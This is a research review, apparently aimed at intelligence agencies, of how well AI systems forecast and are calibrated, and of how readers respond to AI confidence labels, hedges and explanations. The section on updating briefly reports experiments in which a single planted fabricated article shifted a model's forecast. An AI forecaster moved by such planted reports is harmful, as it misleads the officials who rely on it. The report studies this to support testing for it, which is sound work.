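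Whether models add information beyond market prices is still disputed. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a self-published preprint covering 25 ForecastBench rounds, found that leading models added almost none and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added far more in the one round that included human forecasts. But the AI forecasting company FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, the prediction market, between June and September 2026 by betting where its system disagreed with the price. That is some evidence that its system had information the price did not reflect, but three months is a short record, and companies that lose money this way have little reason to publicise it.

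Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on decisions about American interest rates. The newspaper's AI system only matched the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters held at 100% for a cut while the AI dipped below 90%, and the cut came. Good Judgment presents this as better judgement, but one correct forecast is weak evidence for that.

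For an intelligence agency, the source of a forecast's accuracy matters more than which forecaster scores best. Using a market price is sensible where one exists. But there is no liquid market on whether a particular general will defect, and a system's record with access to prices shows little about how well it would forecast without them.

### Accuracy is not calibration

All these contests rank forecasters by overall accuracy, so a tie with the superforecasters does not show good calibration. A forecaster can partly make up for poor calibration with good discrimination, as System C does in the scoring examples.

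A good Brier score limits calibration error, but only loosely. Calibration error is one part of the score, and the other two parts together can't be negative, so the error can't exceed the score itself. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on market questions, so the typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies could in principle be as large as 29 percentage points, the square root of 0.083.

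Cassi told the institute that current models are already broadly well calibrated, and that it therefore does not recalibrate its forecasts. A company's description of its own system is weak evidence, and a reliability diagram would be more convincing. Two studies that measured calibration directly found miscalibration in opposite directions.

In KalshiBench, Nel tested five models on Kalshi questions that settled in October and November 2025. Nel found all five overconfident even though the prompt instructed them to be calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The higher figures are unreliable because GPT-5.2, and apparently at least one other model, rated its own answer instead of the chance of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered "no" 204 times but put "yes" below 50% only 42 times.

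Another part of Nel's results largely avoids this problem. It takes the probability the model gave to whichever answer it rated more likely, so that forecasts of 5% and 95% both count as 95% confidence, and compares that with whether the answer was right.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Excess confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
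| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% |

The finding that all five models were overconfident therefore still holds, but the differences between them are much smaller than one would infer from their ECEs. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, whereas a calibrated model would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

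Claude mostly followed the instructions when giving its probabilities, so its reliability figures are usable. It gave 36 events an average probability of 5%, and 19% of them happened. It gave 20 events an average of 95%, and 70% of them happened. These groups are small, but luck does not fully explain the gaps. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities would typically have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06, and Claude's was twice that.

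Nel also concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. The three models that Nel describes as reasoning at length, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, have the most excess confidence in the table. But they come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a better-controlled test, comparing standard versions of models with versions of the same models set to reason more. The versions set to reason more scored better in all eight pairs. Every pair answered the same questions, so the eight results are not independent, and the scores mix calibration with discrimination. Even so, a large loss of calibration would have been hard to miss under logarithmic scoring.

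### The 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found the opposite fault, underconfidence, in football forecasts. Four AI assistants with web search (Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok) forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. For each match, they gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, placed a virtual bet of up to $100, and reviewed their forecasts afterward.

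With three possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of three squared errors, so it runs from 0 to 2, and assigning each outcome a probability of one-third scores 0.667. The betting market scored 0.469 and the best assistant 0.471. The four assistants chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. Only 12% of Gemini's forecasts mentioned the odds, but its probabilities were still close to the market's. The forecasts were so similar that agreement among the four assistants gives a reader little more evidence than one forecast would.

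The study includes some of the most recent published reliability diagrams for general-purpose models. All four assistants were underconfident about their favourites. Gemini had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.068, followed by Grok at 0.097, ChatGPT at 0.111 and Claude at 0.116.

The tournament probably explains this more than the models do. There were fewer upsets than usual, and teams that the market put near 62% won 78% of the time, so anyone who followed the market looked underconfident. The sample is also too small to rank the assistants. If the 104 favourites fell evenly into five groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an ECE of about 0.09, in the middle of the reported range.

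The bets give a better idea of what the assistants added to the market odds. Claude cited the odds in every forecast but bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, and lost 18% of its stakes. Someone who bet $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any assistant. The paper says that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four assistants, but its figures show that Grok made a 33% return on such bets. Grok made only five of them, too few to change the general conclusion.

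The results of KalshiBench and the World Cup test are compatible. The models on KalshiBench had only the question to go on and were overconfident, while the assistants in the World Cup test could look up the odds and largely reproduced the market's calibration, including its errors that summer. The newer models may also be better calibrated without the odds, but neither study can show this because the two differed in models, questions and available information.

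### Updating on new information

An analyst should revise a probability when the evidence changes. If an army mobilises between Monday and Friday, an 80% forecast that was well calibrated on Monday is no use on Friday unless the analyst has updated it.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares changes in a model's forecasts with changes in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts over the same period. The model first gave a forecast for each of 203 Metaculus questions as of the question's opening date, then gave another after receiving a later news item. The comparison covered 1,613 pairs of question and news item.

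The models' updates were often too small or inconsistent. The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, only 35% of the time. Agreement was higher when models were asked directly whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, at about 49% for the largest reasoning model. This suggests that the models identified the effect of the news better than their probabilities showed. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given all the news since the opening date instead of only the latest item.

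The study provides little evidence about today's leading systems because its models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, are tiny by current standards. The models also saw only a headline and a short excerpt, while the crowd may have changed its forecasts for reasons that were not in the news item. The sizes of the changes are hard to compare because the researchers rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that 100% became about 73%, but converted the models' ten-point ratings directly to a scale from 0 to 1.

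It makes sense to compare a model's updated forecast with the crowd's instead of the final outcome, because a model that jumps to 100% when the news justifies 60% has made an error even if the event later happens. But a crowd can also underreact or overreact, so agreement with it does not prove that the model updated correctly.

Larger systems can respond to new evidence. Murphy's agent revises its probability after every search and scored very well on ForecastBench, although a good final score does not show that each revision was the right size. Forecasts can also move too readily, as in the Eternis-Forecaster experiments, where a single fabricated article usually shifted the forecast. An agency could test a system with genuine, irrelevant and planted reports, and check that the probability moves by a sensible amount for each.

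### How far these questions resemble an analyst's

Most of the questions in these tests are short-term, have a yes-or-no answer and can be resolved from public records. The tests are directly relevant to intelligence questions that fit this description, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until March or who will win an election.

Few of the questions in these tests resemble intelligence work. Of KalshiBench's 300 questions, 28% were about sports and 16% about entertainment, and only six were in the "World" category. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider them nearly settled. ForecastBench also asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the longest-range ones can't be scored yet, and the results so far come mostly from the shortest periods.

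Yes-or-no questions are also a narrow format. Metaculus includes numerical and multiple-choice questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) appeared, the institute tested AI systems on conditional judgements, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts told the blog that the systems were improving but probably still behind the best superforecasters. Policymakers often need conditional judgements most, because they want to know what a decision would change.

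The tests also give the machine a finished question with a deadline and rules for settling it, but an analyst first has to notice that a question needs asking. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote forecasting questions that relied on data that did not exist and left it unclear what would count as an answer.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the forecasting questions can be researched and settled from public sources. Any system that can search the web can find news, statistics and prices, and the same kind of source later provides the answer. A judgement about a secret weapons programme may rest on two agents' reports and an intercepted call, one of which may be a deception, and it may never be settled. A system that has matched superforecasters on protests in Niger and American interest rates might still judge that evidence badly, and readers could not tell from its ForecastBench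 score.

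## How readers respond to a machine's stated confidence

A well-calibrated probability helps readers only if they act on it sensibly. Researchers test whether they do by showing people a machine's answers, varying the confidence label or the wording, and recording how much people believe or follow each answer.

Papers on the subject often don't distinguish clearly between more trust, better-placed reliance and better decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 judgements, 70 of them right, and an official who sees no confidence labels acts on 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If labels raise both shares to 80%, the official trusts the system more but acts on 24 wrong judgements instead of 18. If labels raise the share to 80% for right judgements and cut it to 30% for wrong ones, the official's reliance is better placed. Even then, decisions improve only if the official has something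 better to do with the remaining judgements, such as checking them.

### What readers infer without a label

Chatbots usually explain their answers without giving a probability, so readers have to guess the model's confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people do this.

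The 301 participants, all US residents, each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. Participants never saw the model's own confidence. The researchers took this confidence from token probabilities for the exam questions, and for the trivia they used P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true.

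The 122 people who read ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only about 59% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking by the models' own confidence was correct for 75% to 78% of pairs. On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

Readers may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2's accuracy was about 50% on both sets and its readers had the largest calibration error.

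Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them any better at spotting errors. In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of three lengths, with medians of 64 to 115 words, 24 to 34 words, and 9 words. Readers ranked only 54% of pairs correctly with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, which gave just the answer and, in words, how sure the model was.

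### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied how sure the models sounded by instructing each one to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its actual confidence. As one would hope, readers gave the lowest probabilities when the model wrote "not sure" and the highest when it wrote "sure".

To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where it did, such as those for "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability.

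| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5 | Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | Pairs ranked correctly | 78% | 59% | 69% |

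Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the readers' and the model's calibration error the calibration gap. Matched wording cut it from 0.160 to 0.046 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.137 to 0.071 for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o the gap started at only 0.024, and with matched wording the readers' confidence was better calibrated than the model's. The discrimination gap, which is the difference between the readers and the model in ranking pairs, fell from 16 percentage points to 6 for GPT-3.5, from 14 to 9 for PaLM 2 and from 19 to 9 for GPT-4o.

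These are large improvements for three stock phrases, but nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same ratings they then reported. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was 65% of pairs and an ECE of 0.203, a smaller but still clear improvement. Results were similar when another 81 people read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure.

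Instructing a model to sound unsure can also change its reasoning and its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered A to a physics question. When told to explain why it was not sure, it invented a doubt about the physics and concluded that the answer was D. Some readers may have reacted to bad arguments like this one rather than to the words "not sure".

### Better estimates, unchanged decisions

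On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers after reading the model's. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 52% for the model, and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, compared with 47%. Matched wording improved people's estimates of the model's accuracy but not their own answers.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps readers only if they can choose a better one, and the participants lacked the knowledge to do so. When they rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time.

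Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported a similar result in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). According to a summary by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who saw a confidence score for each recommendation accepted more of the high-confidence ones and fewer of the low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the machine were also hard for them. Later work with language models has confirmed that a confidence label can improve reliance without improving decisions.

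That conclusion may be too gloomy for an intelligence agency. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge to fall back on, but an official who doubts a judgement can usually telephone the embassy, ask for more collection or postpone the decision. In the earlier example, where checking a judgement cost 1 unit and acting on a false one cost 7, a label that identified the doubtful judgements would save money even if the official knew nothing about the subject.

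### Hedges in the right and wrong places

First-person hedging is a common way for chatbots to express doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with answers that opened with phrases like the one in the title. Poelitz and colleagues report that the hedges made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them.

Whether lower acceptance helps readers depends on which answers they stop accepting. If a hedge appears on every answer and lowers acceptance equally for right and wrong ones, it helps only when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose such a hedge cuts acceptance from 80% to 60%. If 70% of the answers are right, the share that readers handle correctly, by accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, falls from 62% to 54%. If only 36% are right, that share rises from 42% to 47%.

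Poelitz and colleagues tested selective hedging with a puzzle. A person who can see the finished pattern describes the next piece, and an AI picks one of 24 easily confused pieces and reports what it has done. The researchers showed 210 British residents recorded games in which GPT-4.1 played the AI's part, and asked them to accept, question or change each move. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

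Each participant saw one of five versions of the game. The last column below is an estimate of how often people responded correctly, calculated from the acceptance rates and the AI's 36% accuracy.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct responses (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
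| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message alone, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Half of the improvement in the third row came from the description of the piece the AI had picked. People who read it thought the AI sounded just as confident as before, but they could compare the piece with the instruction and see that the piece was wrong. The equivalent in an intelligence report would be to name the sources and facts behind a judgement so that readers can check them.

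The hedges in the third row supplied the other half, but no real system could produce them, because the researchers used the true answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. A hedge therefore always marked an error. Participants did not know this, and they still accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge. Because most moves were wrong, someone who questioned every move would have responded correctly about 64% of the time, nearly as often as the people who saw these hedges.

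Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% expected from hedging at random. People who saw a hedge on a right move accepted the move 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw the same moves without one. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good, but their data don't quite establish this, because the overall differences from the description alone were not statistically significant.

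The result also provides little evidence about hedges based on better signals. The model's stated beliefs ranked 65% of pairs correctly across a larger set of moves, but only 50% on the moves in this study, which is no better than chance, so a hedge based on them could hardly have helped. The matched wording of Steyvers and colleagues worked much better because those models' own confidence ranked at least 75% of pairs correctly. How well the underlying confidence ranks pairs seems to matter more than the choice of hedging phrase.

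### Whether readers notice a wrong label

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that people rarely noticed when an AI's stated confidence was consistently too high or too low. In the experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between three groups of 42.

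| Average stated confidence | Adoption of the AI's suggestions | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was 10 percentage points too high or too low, people lost nearly half the benefit of having the AI. They followed more bad advice when the confidence was too high and rejected more good advice when it was too low. They were still better off than with no AI.

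Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident. Random guessing among the three options would have done slightly better. Most people thought the confidence levels were about right, which is unsurprising because they received no feedback on which answers were correct. Even with feedback, they would have needed about 137 settled judgements to distinguish a true accuracy of 70% from a stated confidence of 80%, according to the standard formula in the section on calibration records.

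The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly either, although one group adopted 70% of the suggestions and another 40%. An agency that surveyed its readers about their trust in an AI system could therefore miss a large change in how they used it.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, marked each practice answer as right or wrong, and reported the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice.

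Participants learned that the underconfident AI was right more often than its stated confidence implied. This should have raised their trust in its answers, but their average rating of its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4. They seem to have taken the inaccurate confidence levels as a sign that the predictions were unreliable too. A warning such as "this system's probabilities tend to be too low" may therefore backfire, and printing a corrected number is probably safer than asking readers to correct it themselves. The experiment gave all the help together, so it can't show whether the warning or the feedback caused the loss of trust.

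### Learning to correct a wrong label

People can learn to adjust for a miscalibrated machine when they get plenty of fast feedback and have no other information. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play a 50-round game. In each round, an AI picked the colour it judged to have the most dots in a one-second animation and gave its confidence, and the participant judged whether it was right. The numbers of dots were secretly equal, so only the confidence figure could help participants judge. After every round, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

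The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the game. The versions differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% ("standard") | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

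By the end, people with the overconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. Reversal was much harder to learn, and 44% of participants in that group had still not learned the pattern in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that has the same form as Platt scaling and converts the AI's stated confidence into the reader's belief that the AI is right. The constant, b, is the reader's general trust in the AI, and the slope, w, is how strongly the reader responds to its confidence. After each round, both values change in proportion to the reader's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the reader's belief. The formula correctly predicted 75% of participants' judgements.

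At the start, typical values were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so people took a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 90% as about 89%. If the AI is then wrong after stating 90%, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, using the learning rates estimated for the overconfident version. The reader now takes 90% as about 82% and 50% as about 55%, so one confident error makes the reader more sceptical at other confidence levels too.

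This is encouraging, but the game was far easier than reading real forecasts. Its confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and an ideal player could have judged 97% of rounds correctly. The published settings imply that the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it stated 80%, but only about 26% of the time when it stated 70%. Participants only had to learn to believe it when it stated 80% or more and disbelieve it otherwise. Even the "standard" AI was not calibrated in the usual sense, since it was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60%. Participants never had to learn that a stated 90% meant 80%, though an analytic system is more likely to have that kind of fault.

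Feedback is also much slower in intelligence work. Participants had 50 lessons in one short session. The same number would take five months if ten judgements were settled each month. Li and Steyvers warn that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder.

### Quiz experts who ignored the numbers

Experts may pay little attention to confidence figures when they have better evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. Teams of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. The 16 AI systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

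The teams' accuracy rose from 43% on their first answers to 82% on their final answers. Someone who used hindsight to always pick the better of the two AI answers would have scored only 78%.

Gor and colleagues report that an AI's confidence score did not strongly predict whether a team switched to its answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions and found that teams cited agreement between the AIs as a reason in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35% and the confidence score in only 2%. When teams followed the score, they were right 52% of the time.

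Ignoring the scores was sensible, because when the people and the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest confidence worked little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The two AIs came from different developers, so nothing ensured that their percentages meant the same thing. A report that combines judgements from several models has the same problem unless someone puts the models' confidence levels on a common scale.

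Explanations influenced the teams more. Those that cited specific clues in the question made people about 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But teams were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning better predicted whether the answer was right.

An AI's agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that the strongest teams were especially prone to this.

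In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without consulting their team, and the team could silence them. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence based on only the opening words of a question about Christ, and its team immediately asked to silence it for the rest of the game. Silencing AIs helped eight of the nine teams, but only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late.

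Every team in the tournaments saw the confidence scores, and nobody varied them at random, so the results can't show how teams would have done without the scores. An AI may also have been more confident on easier questions or written better explanations for them.

### When the explanation hides the fault

A fluent explanation may reassure readers about a forecast they ought to question. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using a conventional statistical model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Raters judged the forecasts with or without explanations written by language models.

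The raters were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study is not evidence about human readers. It is relevant to an agency that has one AI system review another's reports to save analysts' time.

The explanations did not significantly improve the raters' accuracy on four tasks, such as estimating the size of a forecast's error. On the fifth, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the raters which forecasts were unreliable. The raters caught 30% of the corrupted forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations had described the corrupted figures as if they made sense.

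The paper's other main claim, that explanations inflate confidence regardless of their content, has weaker support. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with an explanation of a different forecast. Both increases are tiny, and the second narrowly missed statistical significance. However, experiments with people point the same way. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the human-AI team's results.

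### From short tasks to long reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people recruited online who judged dozens of short, unrelated answers in one sitting. Li and Steyvers paid a one-cent bonus for each correct judgement. An official who may have to explain a failed evacuation has much stronger reasons to read carefully, but also has less time and may already prefer one conclusion.

Experts know things that lay participants don't, which could change the results in either direction. The quiz players were right 92% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge, so when they rightly doubted the machine, they could give a better answer. If readers of intelligence reports can do the same, the experiments with novices underestimate the value of a good label. But an expert with a strong prior view may also dismiss a correct label, or notice it only when it agrees with them. Steyvers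 and colleagues found no significant advantage among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable, but these were members of the public rating themselves, not professionals.

None of these experiments tested how readers respond to a long report, which poses problems that a single answer doesn't. If forty claims each have a label, readers may check only the lowest ones, remember only the label in the summary, or stop looking at labels after the first page. They may also trust a weak claim as much as the strong one beside it. The length effect could be larger in a ten-page report than in a 100-word explanation, or could disappear among people who read such reports every day.

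The machines in the experiments were also wrong unusually often, from 30% of the time in the city task to about 64% in the puzzle, so participants had many errors to notice. Readers of a system that is right 95% of the time would see far fewer errors and may stop checking altogether. The rare false judgement labelled with high confidence would then do the most damage. Such errors would also be hard to study, because a 50-round experiment would contain only two or three errors of any kind.

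A more convincing test would give working analysts and officials the same long report with randomly assigned confidence labels, and record which claims they check, what they decide and whether those decisions prove right. The test would need questions that have been settled but whose answers the participants don't already know, and these are hard to find when the participants follow the subject professionally. Exercises with officials can provide realistic reports and readers, but they usually have too few participants to measure the effect of a label.

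## AI-assisted reports inside intelligence agencies

In January 2024, sixteen senior British officials worked through an imaginary threat to an election, using intelligence that supposedly came from an AI system. The exercise was part of the study at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, in which Hughes and colleagues recommended official guidance on uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers also held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials.

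### How British officials treated AI findings

The officials in the exercise received made-up results from a fictional but technically plausible classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They questioned these results much more closely than officials usually question other intelligence. All of them were uneasy about models that nobody can interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could examine. A minority wanted technical details, such as the system's past use and training.

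They generally trusted AI more to detect an event than to determine its cause. They saw an AI finding as a good reason to investigate, but not as enough to justify high-stakes action.

This is only rough evidence about trust. No second group saw the same results under a human analyst's name, so the comparison with other intelligence depends on the researchers' knowledge of normal practice. Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them. Because the results were fictitious, the exercise couldn't show whether the officials doubted the right ones.

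Some of the caution came from unfamiliarity with AI. One official felt too ignorant of the subject to make a decision. Participants with technical expertise led the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. Hughes and colleagues expect that officials may ask for less assurance as AI becomes part of everyday life. If that happens while the systems stay the same, officials will be placing more trust in equally fallible findings. The training the study recommends for officials has a similar problem. Its stated purpose is to build their trust, but some of them may need to trust a particular system less.

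Officials don't normally question finished reports this closely. According to Hughes and colleagues, busy readers trust the checks that analysts have already made and are expected to take a finished report's confidence ratings at face value. One participant thought that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill or interpretation from its reader. In *AI and Expertise*, an American counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin explains that readers rely on analysts in this way because decision-makers can't watch an enemy's missiles themselves, so they delegate both the watching and the interpretation to an intelligence service.

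Delegation works if someone at a lower level has done the checking. It also means that readers will scrutinize an AI finding more closely only if they know it came from AI. The study's participants generally agreed that a finished report seldom needs more detail than the fact that analysts used AI, and that some minor uses need no mention. One participant worried that describing a tool in detail might lead readers to give it too much weight and ignore other sources.

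### From technical measurements to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose a way of condensing what analysts know about an AI system into something an official can use.

1. Analysts start with several technical measurements, such as error rates, and with information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. They reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
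3. They combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating for the model's results.
4. The rating then helps them choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement of analytic confidence.

The study does not give a formula for any of these steps. An invented example shows what each one can lose.

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 social media accounts, of which 200 belong to a foreign influence operation. Its users can set a low threshold, so that it flags any account that looks slightly suspicious, or a high one.

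| Setting | Accounts flagged | Correctly flagged | Operation's accounts missed | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 360 | 180 | 20 | 50% | 98.0% |
| High threshold | 125 | 120 | 80 | 96% | 99.2% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | none to count | 98.0% |

The three rows look almost the same if "accuracy" means the share of all accounts that the classifier sorts correctly. At the low threshold, the classifier is as accurate as a program that never flags anything, for the same reason that Finley's tornado forecasts looked so good. An official who wants to close hostile accounts needs to know that half of the flagged ones are innocent, while one who wants to know the size of the operation needs to know how many hostile accounts the classifier misses. The first reduction can hide both numbers. A better measure, such as the share of flags that are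 right, would show only one of them.

The origin of the training data is also lost at this point. If the classifier's whole record comes from English-language accounts and analysts now use it on Arabic ones, its accuracy and consistency scores will look as good as before, although nobody has tested it on Arabic. Even when the language stays the same, past consistency is an uncertain guide to future performance. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of models got worse over time as new data diverged from their training data.

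The second reduction merges two kinds of weakness, inaccuracy and inconsistency. One system might be right 80% of the time every month, while another is right 98% of the time in nine months of the year and 66% in the other three, which averages 90%. Both might reasonably get a "moderate" rating, but an official should respond to them differently. Every finding from the first needs corroboration, while with the second the official urgently needs to know whether this is one of the bad months, perhaps because the adversary has changed its methods.

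The last step is the riskiest, because the rating describes the model in general while the Yardstick term describes one judgement. An analyst who knows only that the classifier is 98% accurate might write that a flagged account "almost certainly" belongs to the operation, even though the chance is 50% at the low threshold. An analyst might also count a poor rating twice, softening "highly likely" to "likely" because the system is unreliable and then lowering the analytic confidence for the same reason. An official who sees both might discount the judgement more than it deserves.

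The proposal has sensible safeguards. The rating is only one influence on the wording, and the analyst remains responsible for understanding the technical measurements behind it. Hughes and colleagues also suggest keeping the report simple and letting readers ask for a technical annex. In the exercise, however, only a minority of officials asked for technical details, even though they knew that AI had produced the findings and had an expert in the room. Most readers of an ordinary report would probably see only the rating.

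Reports must simplify, since no minister will read a table of error rates at each threshold. The most important fact fits better in the statement that accompanies a confidence level in the British framework, which already gives the source of the remaining uncertainty. It could be a single line, such as "About half of the accounts this system flags are innocent", which an official can understand without technical training.

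### How caveats disappear on the way up

A caveat can fail to reach readers even after an analyst has written it down. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that finished documents usually leave out the alternative explanations analysts considered and the source biases they weighed. Readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq had this problem too.

A caveat is more likely to be lost when several people shorten a report in turn. If each of four editors keeps a particular caveat nine times out of ten, it reaches the minister only about 66% of the time. This can happen without any editor being careless, because a summary has to leave something out, and the words that qualify a conclusion are easier to cut than the conclusion itself.

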